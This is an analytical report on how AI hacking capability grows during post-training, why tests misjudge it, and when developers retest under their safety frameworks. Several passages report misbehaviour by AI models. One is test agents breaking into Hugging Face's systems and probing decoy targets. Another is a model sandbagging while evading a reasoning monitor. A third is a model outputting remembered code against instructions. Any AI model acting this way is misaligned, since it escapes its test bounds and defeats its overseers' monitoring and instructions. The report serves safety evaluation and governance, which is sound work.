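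GPT-5.5 is harder to explain this way, because it came from a different company and beat AISI's trend within weeks of Mythos Preview. A cause that affected both developers is at least as likely as two separate decisions to train cyber skills at about the same time. If Anthropic disclosed that it had used no cyber environments to train Mythos Preview, the cyber-training explanation would lose its best example.

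### Skills that carry over from programming

Even a developer that knows its own training plans can underestimate a model's cyber skill if it considers only the cyber training, because training on programming can also build hacking skills.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues offer a simple theory of when a skill carries over. In their account, a model first picks a strategy and then carries it out, and reinforcement learning favours the strategies that work on the training problems. On a related new problem, the model drops the other strategies and chooses among the favoured ones in the same proportions as before. In the simplest case, where any suitable strategy succeeds, its success rate becomes

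(probability of strategies that are both favoured and suitable) / (probability of all favoured strategies)

with both probabilities taken from the starting model.

Suppose a model looks for a flaw by running the program to test a guess 20 per cent of the time, searching the code for risky functions 30 per cent of the time, and recalling similar flaws the other 50 per cent. Programming practice then trains it to use only the first two strategies, in the same proportion as before. The model's success rate doubles from 20 to 40 per cent (0.2 / 0.5) if only running the program would reveal the flaw, but falls from 50 per cent to zero if only recalling similar flaws would reveal it.

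In the experiments, training on mathematics raised the Qwen model's success rate on BoxNet, an unrelated reasoning task, from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent, but the same training lowered the success rate of Google's Gemma model. A model's progress in the subject it is trained on is therefore an unreliable guide to its progress in another.

If hacking skill comes largely from programming, the two should improve together. Both improved at a similar pace until February 2026. The best single example is Claude Opus 5, which could write exploits without specific cyber training. Opus 4.7 improved at programming but not at hacking, though Anthropic had tried to limit its cyber skill. The same result without such efforts would be much stronger evidence against this explanation.

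The carry-over of gains from programming to hacking doesn't by itself make forecasts lag. If the two skills keep improving together, a forecaster can use one to predict the other, and AISI's cyber results already included any gains that had carried over. The risk of underestimating cyber progress is greatest for a developer that expects little of it because it has planned little cyber training.

### Training that continues between tests

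A test measures only the checkpoint that the tester received, and the developer may keep training the model for weeks afterwards. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview performed better than an earlier one for which AISI had already published results. It concludes that notable jumps in capability don't always require a new release.

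A short delay matters little at the usual pace of progress. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it grows by about 23 per cent in six weeks. But reinforcement learning can improve a single skill much faster. It raised PrivEsc-LLM's success rate from 79 to 93 per cent in less than half a day.

OpenAI changed its assessment of GPT-6 Astra just as abruptly. On 7 August, it reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that tests over the past few days had shown significant advances. It had concluded "last night" that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, and it confirmed that level on 1 September. It had first treated a model as High, the level below, only in February. OpenAI didn't say when it had last tested Astra before those tests, so the model may have improved suddenly or may have reached this level some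 time before anyone checked.

Testing several checkpoints from one training run would show how much scores change between the last test and release, and so how much these delays matter. But a delay of a few weeks can't explain why Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of trend in Epoch's analysis, or why AISI's Zero Energy forecast was wrong by at least three months.

### Trends fitted to a few models

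AISI bases its doubling times on only the most capable models at each point in time, so a few results determine the trend. Its estimates for the best models also depend heavily on six tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. Tests also don't last long enough to build up much of a record. In Constantin (2026), *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, a security researcher recalls that his company's agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks.

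AISI checked how much its February estimate of the doubling time depended on any one model by leaving out each in turn. The estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Those doubling times imply a 7.6-fold and a 5.3-fold increase over a year, but 1.7-fold and 1.5-fold over three months. The three-month difference is so small that no single model can explain why Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were so far above the trend. The check can't detect a problem that affects every model, such as an unrepresentative set of long tasks.

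The explanation best fits AISI's November 2025 estimate of eight months, because the institute had even fewer models for its earlier estimates. But a small sample should make forecasts too fast as often as too slow, and AISI's doubling times have proved too slow twice in a row. If each direction were equally likely, that would happen a quarter of the time, so chance remains a reasonable explanation. A longer run of forecasts that were all too slow would point to a systematic bias.

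### Can developers predict gains from reinforcement learning?

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 processor-hours studying whether the early part of a reinforcement learning run can predict the rest. In most experiments, they trained a model with eight billion weights on about 52,000 mathematics problems. Every 100 training steps, they had the model answer 1,000 other problems from the same collection 16 times each and recorded its average success rate.

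They found that the success rate R depends on the training compute C in this way:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / [1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ]

R₀ is the starting success rate, and A is the ceiling that the model approaches. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the total gain, and B controls how steeply the success rate climbs. With B = 2, roughly the value for the researchers' best training recipe, the model makes 20 per cent of its total gain by half of C_mid, 80 per cent by twice C_mid and 94 per cent by four times C_mid. Progress is slow, then fast, then slow again, as in the toy learning curve.

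In their largest experiment, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 processor-hours and used it to predict the next 50,000. The results followed the prediction closely. Their forecast for a much larger model, from 16,000 to 45,000 hours, was also accurate. When they repeated a smaller run three times, their estimates of the ceiling agreed to within about two percentage points.

This is good evidence that a developer can predict the later progress of a training run, but each curve applies only to a particular model, set of training data and recipe. For example, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the curve's ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent. Some recipes that did better with little compute did worse with a lot. A forecast based on the old recipe would have missed these changes.

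The fit also excludes roughly the first 1,500 hours, because including them made it less stable. This is a serious limitation for hard hacking tasks, because a model that almost never succeeds may spend a long time in this early phase, and the developer most needs to know when that phase will end.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues tested forecasts on a wider range of tasks. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps of training, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The forecasts worked well for mathematics but were much less reliable for coding and planning.

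They also compared Khatri and colleagues' curve with one that has no ceiling, in which each doubling of compute adds the same amount to the score. The two curves were often almost identical over the first 200 steps. After that, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the curve without a ceiling, while the model trained on both mathematics and coding began to level off. It was hard to tell from the early results alone which model would level off.

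### From a training score to a real attack

A forecast of hacking ability would have to hold for tasks well beyond the training problems. Khatri and colleagues mainly predicted scores on problems from the same collection as the training problems. Scores on AIME, a separate mathematics competition, also rose steadily in their main runs. But in some runs with small batches, scores on other tests stopped improving while scores on problems from the training collection kept rising. Most hacking tasks take many rounds of action, and the researchers left such tasks to future work.

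Compounding would also magnify any error in the forecast. Suppose a developer predicts that a model will complete each step of an attack 95 per cent of the time, give or take two percentage points. For a 32-step attack with no recovery, the predicted success rate ranges from 10 to 38 per cent. If the model can retry each failed step once, the range becomes 85 to 97 per cent. A developer could therefore predict the success rate per step accurately and still badly misjudge the threat because it did not know how well the model would recover from errors.

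The most relevant evidence would be a forecast of a model's success on a cyber range, recorded early in training and checked at the end. Only the developer has the early training results needed for such a forecast, so a gain could be predictable inside the company and still surprise everyone else. The Astra announcement doesn't reveal whether OpenAI had one, so the August test results may have surprised the company or matched what it already expected from its training curves.

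## Do test scores overstate or understate what models can do?

Test scores can be too low or too high. They are often too low on long hacking tasks, because testers stop the model before it has finished. They can be too high on tests built from well-known software, because the model may have seen the software, or even the flaw, during training. When testers compare a model before and after post-training, an error that affects one version more than the other looks like a change in skill.

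### Stopping the model too soon

Testers usually cap the number of tokens a model can use on each task to keep tests affordable. In March 2026, AISI and Irregular reported results from raising the cap on some of their private tasks. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, recent models made good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as testers typically allowed. About 8 per cent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the institute raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt.

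Success rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. In AISI's illustration, a model succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 per cent with 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times over that range, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. The next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens, and each further gain of that size would take twice as many extra tokens as the one before.

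The effect on time horizons is larger. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that the current frontier's 80 per cent time horizon is roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models also gain more from a larger budget than older ones, so the trend over the past year is about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens. A doubling time of 4.7 months at the smaller budget would become about 2.9 months at the larger one. But the budget can't explain why Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat AISI's trend, because AISI gave them the same 2.5 million tokens as earlier models.

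Small token budgets cut off the longest tasks first. On AISI's hacking tasks and METR's software tasks, the fewest tokens any model needed to finish a task rose roughly in line with the time a skilled human would take. No model with a budget below 30 million tokens finished The Last Ones, which takes an expert about 20 hours.

More tokens don't help on every task. AISI found that models soon stopped improving on HealthBench, a health benchmark, as they used more tokens, and concluded that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running an exploit. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports that performance levelled off past a certain number of tokens in every release period it examined, although that number has grown over time. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step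 Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI study of seven models on two cyber ranges, found no plateau. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a plateau can come from a test's limits on turns or time.

AISI and Irregular suggest choosing a token budget by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This cost falls at first as the budget grows, then rises once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. But the budget with the lowest cost per success is more useful for estimating the cost of an attack than for measuring what the model can do, because some tasks may need a larger budget.

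More attempts can also raise a score, but how much depends on why the model fails. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports results for SRE-Bench, in which a model must work out what compiled programs do without seeing their source code. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9 per cent of tasks in one attempt and 68.7 per cent within four. If every task had been equally hard and the attempts independent, four attempts would have solved about 96 per cent. Sol's failures were evidently concentrated on tasks that it could rarely or never solve. GPT-6 Astra went from 88.0 to 99.2 per cent, so further attempts could fix most of its failures.

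### Scaffolds, refusals and easy tests

A capable model can score poorly if its scaffold is weak. Cheng and colleagues report that one model other than Mythos Preview exploited two of ExploitBench's 41 flaws to run its own code, but only with a proprietary scaffold. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* reports that the open model GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 challenges in a capture-the-flag test by the company Graphistry. Claude Opus solved 35 with Graphistry's own scaffold, while some other setups using proprietary models tied with GLM-5.2. The scaffold may therefore account for part of the seven-challenge gap.

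Refusals lower scores too, and correcting for them is difficult. On a 60-question biology test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra answered 38 questions correctly, or 63.33 per cent. Counting every refusal or deliberately incomplete answer as a success raised its score to 54, or 90.00 per cent. SecureBio, a non-profit that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its scores. Its method would give 38 out of 44 here, or about 86 per cent.

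OpenAI's adjustment gives a cautious upper limit on what the model can do, but it can also make a model that refuses more often look more capable. Astra refused more often than earlier models in some of the biology tests, and OpenAI attributes large jumps in the reported scores mostly to safety training.

A model could also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, the model's accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of the deliberate errors. Astra can therefore hide its ability when told to, but these results aren't evidence that it does so unprompted.

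Easy tests understate the differences between strong models. On Irregular's short Atomic Challenges, average success at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities rose from 85 per cent for Sol to 100 per cent for Astra, and success at network attacks rose from 94 to 100 per cent. On the much harder FrontierCyber, Astra solved about two and a half times as many challenges as Sol. But similar scores don't always mean that a test is too easy. On evading security tools, Sol scored 51 per cent and Astra scored 52 per cent, though much higher scores were possible.

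### Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench

ExploitBench may overstate what models can do, because the security flaws it uses are old enough that models may have been trained on descriptions of them. Each task gives the model the patch for a flaw and a vulnerable version of V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra scored 100 per cent and Sol scored 78.5 per cent.

A perfect score can include failed attempts. OpenAI gave Astra five attempts at each flaw and awarded full marks if any of them ended with the model running its own code. If all 41 flaws were equally hard and the attempts independent, a model with a 56 per cent chance of success on each attempt would have an even chance of a perfect score.

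OpenAI suspected that memory had also helped. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different flaw from 2024 and used it to run its own code. This skill is useful, since a real attacker could do the same on an unpatched machine, but it is different from turning an unfamiliar flaw into an exploit.

OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0 per cent and Sol 5.5 per cent. Astra also found two zero-days and used them in its exploits, which it could not have done from memory alone.

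The fall from 100 to 39 per cent doesn't measure how much the model had benefited from memory, because the tests differ in other ways. The new one requires the model to run its own code in V8 and in official Chrome releases, and OpenAI says some of the flaws may not allow this. The scoring also appears to be stricter. A score of 39.0 per cent on 20 flaws equals 7.8 flaws, which isn't a whole number, so the score is probably an average over repeated attempts. If a model succeeded on 39 per cent of attempts at every flaw, it would exploit about 92 per cent of them at least once in five attempts. The change in scoring alone could therefore account for much of the fall.

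The comparison with Sol is more informative, because both models faced the same new flaws. Astra still scored higher, so memory of old flaws can't fully explain its lead. But a limit of 300 turns held Sol back, and OpenAI reports that Sol scored 11.5 per cent when it ran into fewer limits. By that measure, Astra's score is 3.4 times Sol's, down from about seven times, although Astra might also have improved with a looser limit.

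Nor can post-training take all the credit for the gap, because OpenAI attributes Astra to advances in pretraining as well as reinforcement learning.

### Remembered code and GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, is a much better subject for studying post-training. Z.ai says in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training". It reports that GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's scores on exploitation benchmarks, and that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" as it scaled up post-training. This is the most direct admission of surprise by a developer so far. But Z.ai ran the tests itself, and its statement includes no forecast to compare with the results.

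Irregular's independent evaluation in October 2026 supports the claim of progress. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* reports that GLM-5.3 refused none of 13 simulated attacks and completed three at least once. These attacks, from Irregular's CyScenarioBench, require a model to choose a route, carry out a series of dependent steps and recover from failures. Irregular called this the strongest result it had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular had already tested GLM-5.2 on the same benchmark, and its *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GLM-5.2 did best on short technical tasks.

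In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. According to a review of the transcripts, done partly by an AI agent, code that the model reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs examined. A model that remembers the original program can find a planted flaw by comparing the two versions. This method doesn't work for zero-days, because the original program already contains the flaw.

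In some runs, the remembered code gave GLM-5.3 an early clue, but in others it only supported a conclusion the model had already reached. The 80 per cent figure therefore doesn't mean that the model would have failed four-fifths of those runs without its memory. The figure also doesn't apply to the three completed attacks, which took place in simulated networks.

Cutting off internet access doesn't stop a model from using remembered code, because the code is stored in its weights. Instructions don't solve the problem either. When Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to output remembered code, the model repeatedly output it anyway and used it to reach correct answers. Irregular has seen closed models use remembered code too.

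Post-training can inflate test scores further. Xiaomi draws practice flaws from OSS-Fuzz, and ExploitGym draws many of its tasks from the same service. A developer that trained a model on OSS-Fuzz flaws and tested it on ExploitGym could raise the score partly by teaching the model about the particular programs that appear in both, even if none of the test's flaws were used in training.

### Shortcuts and missing defenders

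Checking how a model succeeded can change both its score and the gap between models. The ExploitGym scores for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 count only exploits of the intended flaw. Counting every recovered flag would raise Mythos Preview's total from 157 to 226 and Opus 4.6's from 15 to 36, reducing the ratio between them from 10.5 to 6.3. Finding an easier flaw can be a real hacking skill, but counting it makes the score a worse measure of the skill testers meant to assess.

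Some shortcuts involve attacking systems outside the test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking the ExploitGym test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later built a version of the test with decoy targets in the surrounding infrastructure. It reported on 1 September that Sol, without its production safeguards, had tried to reach the decoys in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. Breaking out of a test may take more skill than passing it, so an attempt to do so invalidates the score but doesn't show that the model is weak.

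A small oversight in a test can reveal the answer. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model had to pick out proteins that would bind to a target without being told how many there were. Some checkpoints worked out from the name of a setting, which included "single_true", that there was only one.

Success against a simplified target can also overstate what a model could do against a real one. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* notes that the institute's ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and did not penalise models for setting off alerts. Suppose a model completes a 32-step attack on such a range 60 per cent of the time. If defenders had a 5 per cent chance of stopping it at each step, it would get past them at all 32 steps only 19 per cent of the time, and its success rate would fall to about 12 per cent.

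OpenAI's browser test shows how testers can resolve such doubts. Astra produced a working attack after 29 hours, but experts found that the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release. OpenAI then asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official version, and it succeeded in another 12 hours. Irregular, by contrast, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The results may differ because of the targets or the resources, since OpenAI let Astra run up to 64 additional agents at once.

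### How the errors distort a measured gain

An error common to both models may roughly cancel out. But post-training often changes what causes the errors, such as a model's willingness to help, its familiarity with the tasks and its tendency to take shortcuts.

| Source of error | Effect on a score | Effect on the measured gain from post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Small budget | Too low, especially on long tasks | Too small if the model has learned to work for longer, too large if it has only become faster |
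| Unfamiliar scaffold | Too low | Too large if training taught the model that scaffold's commands |
| Refusals | Too low | Too large if training removed them, too small if it added them |
| Easy test | Near the maximum for every strong model | Too small |
| Practice on similar tasks, or remembered code | Too high | Too large |
| Cheating | Too high | Too large if training rewarded shortcuts, too small if it removed them |
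| No defenders | Too high | Too large if the trained model succeeds by noisier methods |

Testing the starting model and the trained model on both familiar and new tasks can separate some of these effects. Suppose the starting model solves 20 per cent of each kind, and the trained model solves 60 per cent of tasks resembling its training and 35 per cent of new ones. The gain is 40 points on familiar tasks and 15 on new ones, so 25 points of the gain on familiar tasks come from practice that didn't carry over.

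Now suppose the starting model refused a quarter of the new tasks, while the trained model refused none. The starting model succeeded on 20 out of every 75 tasks it attempted, or about 27 per cent. If the refused tasks were of average difficulty, training raised skill on new tasks by only about eight points. A developer that reported the 40-point gain would have overstated the improvement about fivefold, even though every score was accurate.

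Test scores can also understate the improvement from training. If training taught the model to keep making progress after 10 million tokens, a test that stopped both models at 2.5 million would miss most of the improvement.

### What a sound comparison needs

GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 would be good models for such a comparison because they share a base model and outside researchers can run both. Refusals should have little effect on the results. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop exploits, and GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's attack scenarios.

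For a fair comparison, testers need to give both models the same tools, prompts and limits, and preferably repeat the test with a second scaffold that neither model has used in training. Testers can give each attempt a large budget and record when it succeeds, then work out the success rate at every smaller budget without running the test again. This works only if the model doesn't change its behaviour as the limit approaches. One version of ExploitBench warns models to finish when they are running out of turns, so measuring their success rate at a smaller budget would require separate runs.

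Testers should use new tasks, either flaws disclosed after both models' training data ends or programs written for the test and kept private. SRE-Bench, for example, uses 262 compiled files made from 19 privately developed programs. Such tasks are scarce and expensive. OpenAI's newer V8 test has only 20 flaws, and Anthropic's updated test of attacks on smart contracts has only 12. Testers should also vary the difficulty of the tasks, so that neither model scores near zero or near the maximum on all of them.

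Detecting a rise in success rate from 30 to 45 per cent with 80 per cent reliability takes about 160 independent attempts per model. At the average of $10 per attempt that AISI paid for its 50-million-token runs, comparing two models would cost about $3,200. But repeated attempts at the same task aren't independent. If their correlation is 0.5, ten attempts at each of 20 tasks provide about as much information as 36 independent attempts. Adding tasks is therefore usually more useful than repeating the same ones. Tasks can also overlap: SRE-Bench's 262 files come from only 19 programs, so they may be worth far fewer independent tasks.

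Before relying on a check, testers should confirm that it accepts a known correct solution and rejects an unfinished one. ExploitBench runs each exploit under several random arrangements of memory, so a model can't pass by copying an address that worked once, and it scans transcripts for other forms of cheating. Testers should also read a sample of successes from both models to look for remembered code, leaked answers and unintended flaws. Reading failures is just as useful, because it distinguishes a model that ran out of turns halfway through a promising attack from one that never found the flaw.

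## When must a developer test again during post-training, and what follows from the result?

A developer should test again whenever training since the last test could have moved the model past a capability threshold, a level of skill at which the developer has promised stronger safeguards. During reinforcement learning, that may mean testing every few days. Published rules have been looser. Anthropic's earlier policy allowed up to six months of fine-tuning before a full assessment, and OpenAI's policy lets the company use its own forecasts to decide when to test during development.

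A test shows only which side of the threshold one checkpoint is on. Suppose a developer tests a model in March, finds it safely below the threshold, keeps training it and releases it in May. If the model crosses the threshold in April, a second test just before release would reveal this, but by then staff could have used the stronger model for weeks with safeguards chosen for the weaker one. A model with hacking skills and access to tools can also do damage during training or testing, before anyone plans a release.

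### What prompts a new test

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required a full assessment if a model was "notably more capable" than the last one fully assessed, or if six months of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. It defined "notably more capable" as a fourfold increase in effective compute, which accounts for better training methods as well as more computing power. A senior official could also order an assessment at any time.

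The second trigger covered models that improve a good deal without a large increase in compute. Anthropic counted calendar time because it had no better way to measure the effect of such improvements, but cyber capabilities can grow a lot in six months. If the length of cyber task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026, it grows 2.4-fold in six months. Mythos Preview went from first internal use to its system card in six weeks.

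Neither trigger led to a fixed limit on hacking skill. Anthropic's 2025 policy set thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research, but listed cyber operations among the capabilities that needed further study. Anthropic promised to test for cyber operations either before or after release.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July 2026, requires the company to publish Risk Reports on what its models can do, how they might cause harm, what protections are in place and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. The policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but appears to have no separate threshold for cyber attacks. A Risk Report describes models at the time of publication, so it can become outdated as post-training continues.

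Anthropic also commits to less than before when a model crosses a threshold. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't promise to follow alone. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company can report that industry-wide risk is unacceptably high and still proceed.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to new or updated deployments with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards don't address. These include every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, major new agents used only inside the company, and minor updates that bring unexpectedly large gains. A change in access, such as letting customers fine-tune a model, can also count. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework.

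If OpenAI's forecasts suggest that a model still in training will pose a severe risk before release, the company promises to choose "an appropriate checkpoint" to assess. This rule works only as well as the forecasts, whose accuracy for hacking is still unproven.

A footnote creates another gap. If OpenAI has judged a model to be below its High level, fine-tuned versions ordinarily need no extra safety measures unless there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. For most fine-tuning, this avoids unnecessary work. But Z.ai reported that post-training alone had improved GLM-5.3's hacking skill faster than it expected. A developer in that position might have no reason to suspect a significant rise until it ran the test. A short automated test of every fine-tuned version would close most of this gap with little effort.

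The Frontier Model Forum suggests using training compute to decide which models need attention, then comparing each one with a reference model to see whether it is materially more capable. During post-training, developers have to rely mainly on the comparison, because a little extra compute can greatly improve one skill. The most useful reference is the last checkpoint the developer fully tested.

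### How the law counts post-training

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The total includes pretraining, fine-tuning, and the generation of synthetic data. A model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations of pretraining and 2 × 10²⁴ of post-training would therefore exceed the threshold during post-training. California's frontier AI law sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and explicitly counts reinforcement learning.

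These totals determine which models the law covers, but they are poor triggers for retesting. A frontier model may pass both thresholds during pretraining, and after that there is no further threshold to show how much post-training it has received.

A separate EU rule applies when one company modifies another's model. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, the company generally takes on a provider's duties if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used 3.75 per cent as much compute as its pretraining. A company could use almost nine times that share to improve someone else's model before reaching the Commission's threshold, and a narrow gain in hacking skill could require far less compute.

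The EU's code of practice for these models comes closer to a retesting rule. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI commits under EU rules to consider at least every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. It must also revise a report if post-training changes a model's capabilities, but a developer can't do this reliably unless it tests often enough to notice the change.

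OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets the EU and Californian rules. It covers models the company has released and, for some risks, models it uses internally. The framework allows for risk assessment during development but sets no schedule for it. Its highest tier for cyber attacks is defined in almost the same words as the Critical threshold in the Preparedness Framework.

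### The Astra case

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if, with no person involved, it can find zero-days "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working exploits for them. It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a broad goal.

At the High level of OpenAI's framework, the company must have strong safeguards before release and strong security during development. At the Critical level, it must also reduce the risk of severe harm during development, whether or not it plans a release, and must "halt further development" until it has specified what safeguards and security would be good enough.

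OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, before the company applied this rule to Astra. The models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unnamed pre-release model, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns*. OpenAI says that Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company immediately paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access.

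On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It paused only the internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, including during training and testing. OpenAI also told the White House it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

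On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, and so was a significant share of other work on Astra. The company now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that gave tools to models at least as capable as Sol. Staff were expected to stop the activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that an alarm about a critical security boundary was false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the models it covered.

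OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after introducing new security requirements, and designated Astra as Critical on 1 September. It began releasing the model on 3 September, after concluding that its safeguards reduced the risk enough. A Critical result therefore doesn't prohibit release, but it changes what the developer must do beforehand. At launch, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cyber work.

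Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls this the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety concerns. But the Astra test result only partly explains the pause. On 1 September, OpenAI said the two-week pause followed the Hugging Face incident, and its August announcement gave both the incident and Astra as reasons for slowing down. The clearest effects of the test result were the extra monitoring of the model and the hold on Astra work that lacked the new controls.

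OpenAI's response was also narrower than the phrase "halt further development" implies, because some training continued throughout August under stricter controls. This may have been consistent with the rule, since OpenAI had not yet confirmed that Astra was Critical and was still specifying new controls. But in 2025 OpenAI had said that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. Eleven days after it first suspected that Astra had reached that level, it was still describing the update as future work.

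The definition also leaves a lot to judgement. OpenAI's published evidence includes complete attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, but OpenAI doesn't say how many systems count as "many". The Frontier Model Forum notes that its members agree little on security best practice, so developers could disagree about what counts as "hardened". Irregular saw no successful attacks by Astra on fully hardened targets. OpenAI's decision was reasonable despite this uncertainty, because waiting for proof would have meant continuing to train a possibly Critical model under weaker controls.

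*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from 2025, makes the broader objection that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it generally doesn't say how confident OpenAI must be that its safeguards will work. In the Astra case, the company set the standard, judged whether it had met that standard and decided when to resume training.

### Testing at fixed amounts of reinforcement learning

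The most direct solution is to test at fixed intervals during reinforcement learning, such as every 100 training steps. The computing cost would be manageable. GPT-6 Astra's successful runs on AISI's hardest range had a median cost of $429, so 12 runs at each of ten checkpoints would cost around $51,000, or about 2 per cent of what Xiaomi spent on reinforcement learning for its largest model.

The bigger obstacle is the time that tests take. Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, and expert assessments of browsers and operating systems can take longer. If training continues during a test, the result applies to a checkpoint that is already days old. A developer can reduce the delay by running short automated tests often and saving the long ones for checkpoints where the short tests show a clear rise. OpenAI already divides its tests this way, into automated evaluations and "deep dives", though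 its framework doesn't tie either to a fixed amount of training.

Equal amounts of reinforcement learning don't produce equal gains, which is the strongest objection to testing only after a set amount of training. A hundred steps on new cyber environments may add a lot to a model's hacking skill, while the same number on office tasks may add nothing. The schedule should therefore include extra tests whenever the developer adds cyber or coding environments or changes the scaffold.

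### Leaving a safety margin

A developer can also act before a model reaches the threshold. Anthropic's 2025 policy required it to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold without "surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". If Anthropic couldn't show this, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold. OpenAI similarly says it has treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, as it did with Astra in August.

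The right margin depends on how precise the test is and how much the model could improve before the next result. A simple rule is to act when

upper end of the confidence interval + largest expected gain before the next result ≥ threshold

Suppose the threshold is a 50 per cent success rate on a cyber range. The table shows how many successes would lead the developer to act, using a 95 per cent confidence interval and assuming independent attempts.

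| Attempts per test | Successes needed if the model could gain 15 points | Successes needed if it could gain 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 3 |
| 100 | 26 | 36 |
| 400 | 122 | 161 |

With 12 attempts and a possible gain of 15 points, a single success is enough to trigger stronger safeguards. If the developer makes 400 attempts and tests more often, it can wait until the model succeeds about 40 per cent of the time. More testing therefore reduces false alarms, which lead to unnecessary safeguards and delays.

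The main difficulty is estimating the largest expected gain. On a 32-step attack with no recovery from errors, raising the success rate per step from 95 to 98 per cent increases the share of attacks completed by 33 percentage points, which would exceed either margin in the table. Developers should therefore set the margin by calculating what the model's success rate on individual steps and its ability to recover from errors imply for complete attacks.

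In December 2025, OpenAI said it was planning as though every new model could reach High. Such a cautious margin makes it unlikely that the company will miss a model that reaches the threshold, but if every model is treated as having reached it, the threshold no longer helps the company decide which ones need more protection.

### Trial fine-tuning

A developer can measure how much a model could improve by training a copy on cyber tasks and testing it. Xiaomi's small model reproduced about eight times as many known flaws after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as before, so a test of the starting model alone would have badly underestimated what post-training could achieve.

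Trial fine-tuning is most important when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, because anyone could then do the same training. OpenAI's framework lists this case as an example of matching tests to the access an attacker would have. Trial fine-tuning is also useful before a long internal training run. Normann and colleagues trained their small model very cheaply, but a trial on a frontier model would cost far more and need many suitable environments.

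One objection is that the trial deliberately creates the dangerous model the developer is worried about. The copy needs strict isolation from the start, and someone could steal its weights. OpenAI now applies its strictest security to all work on cyber models, which would make such trials slower and more expensive.

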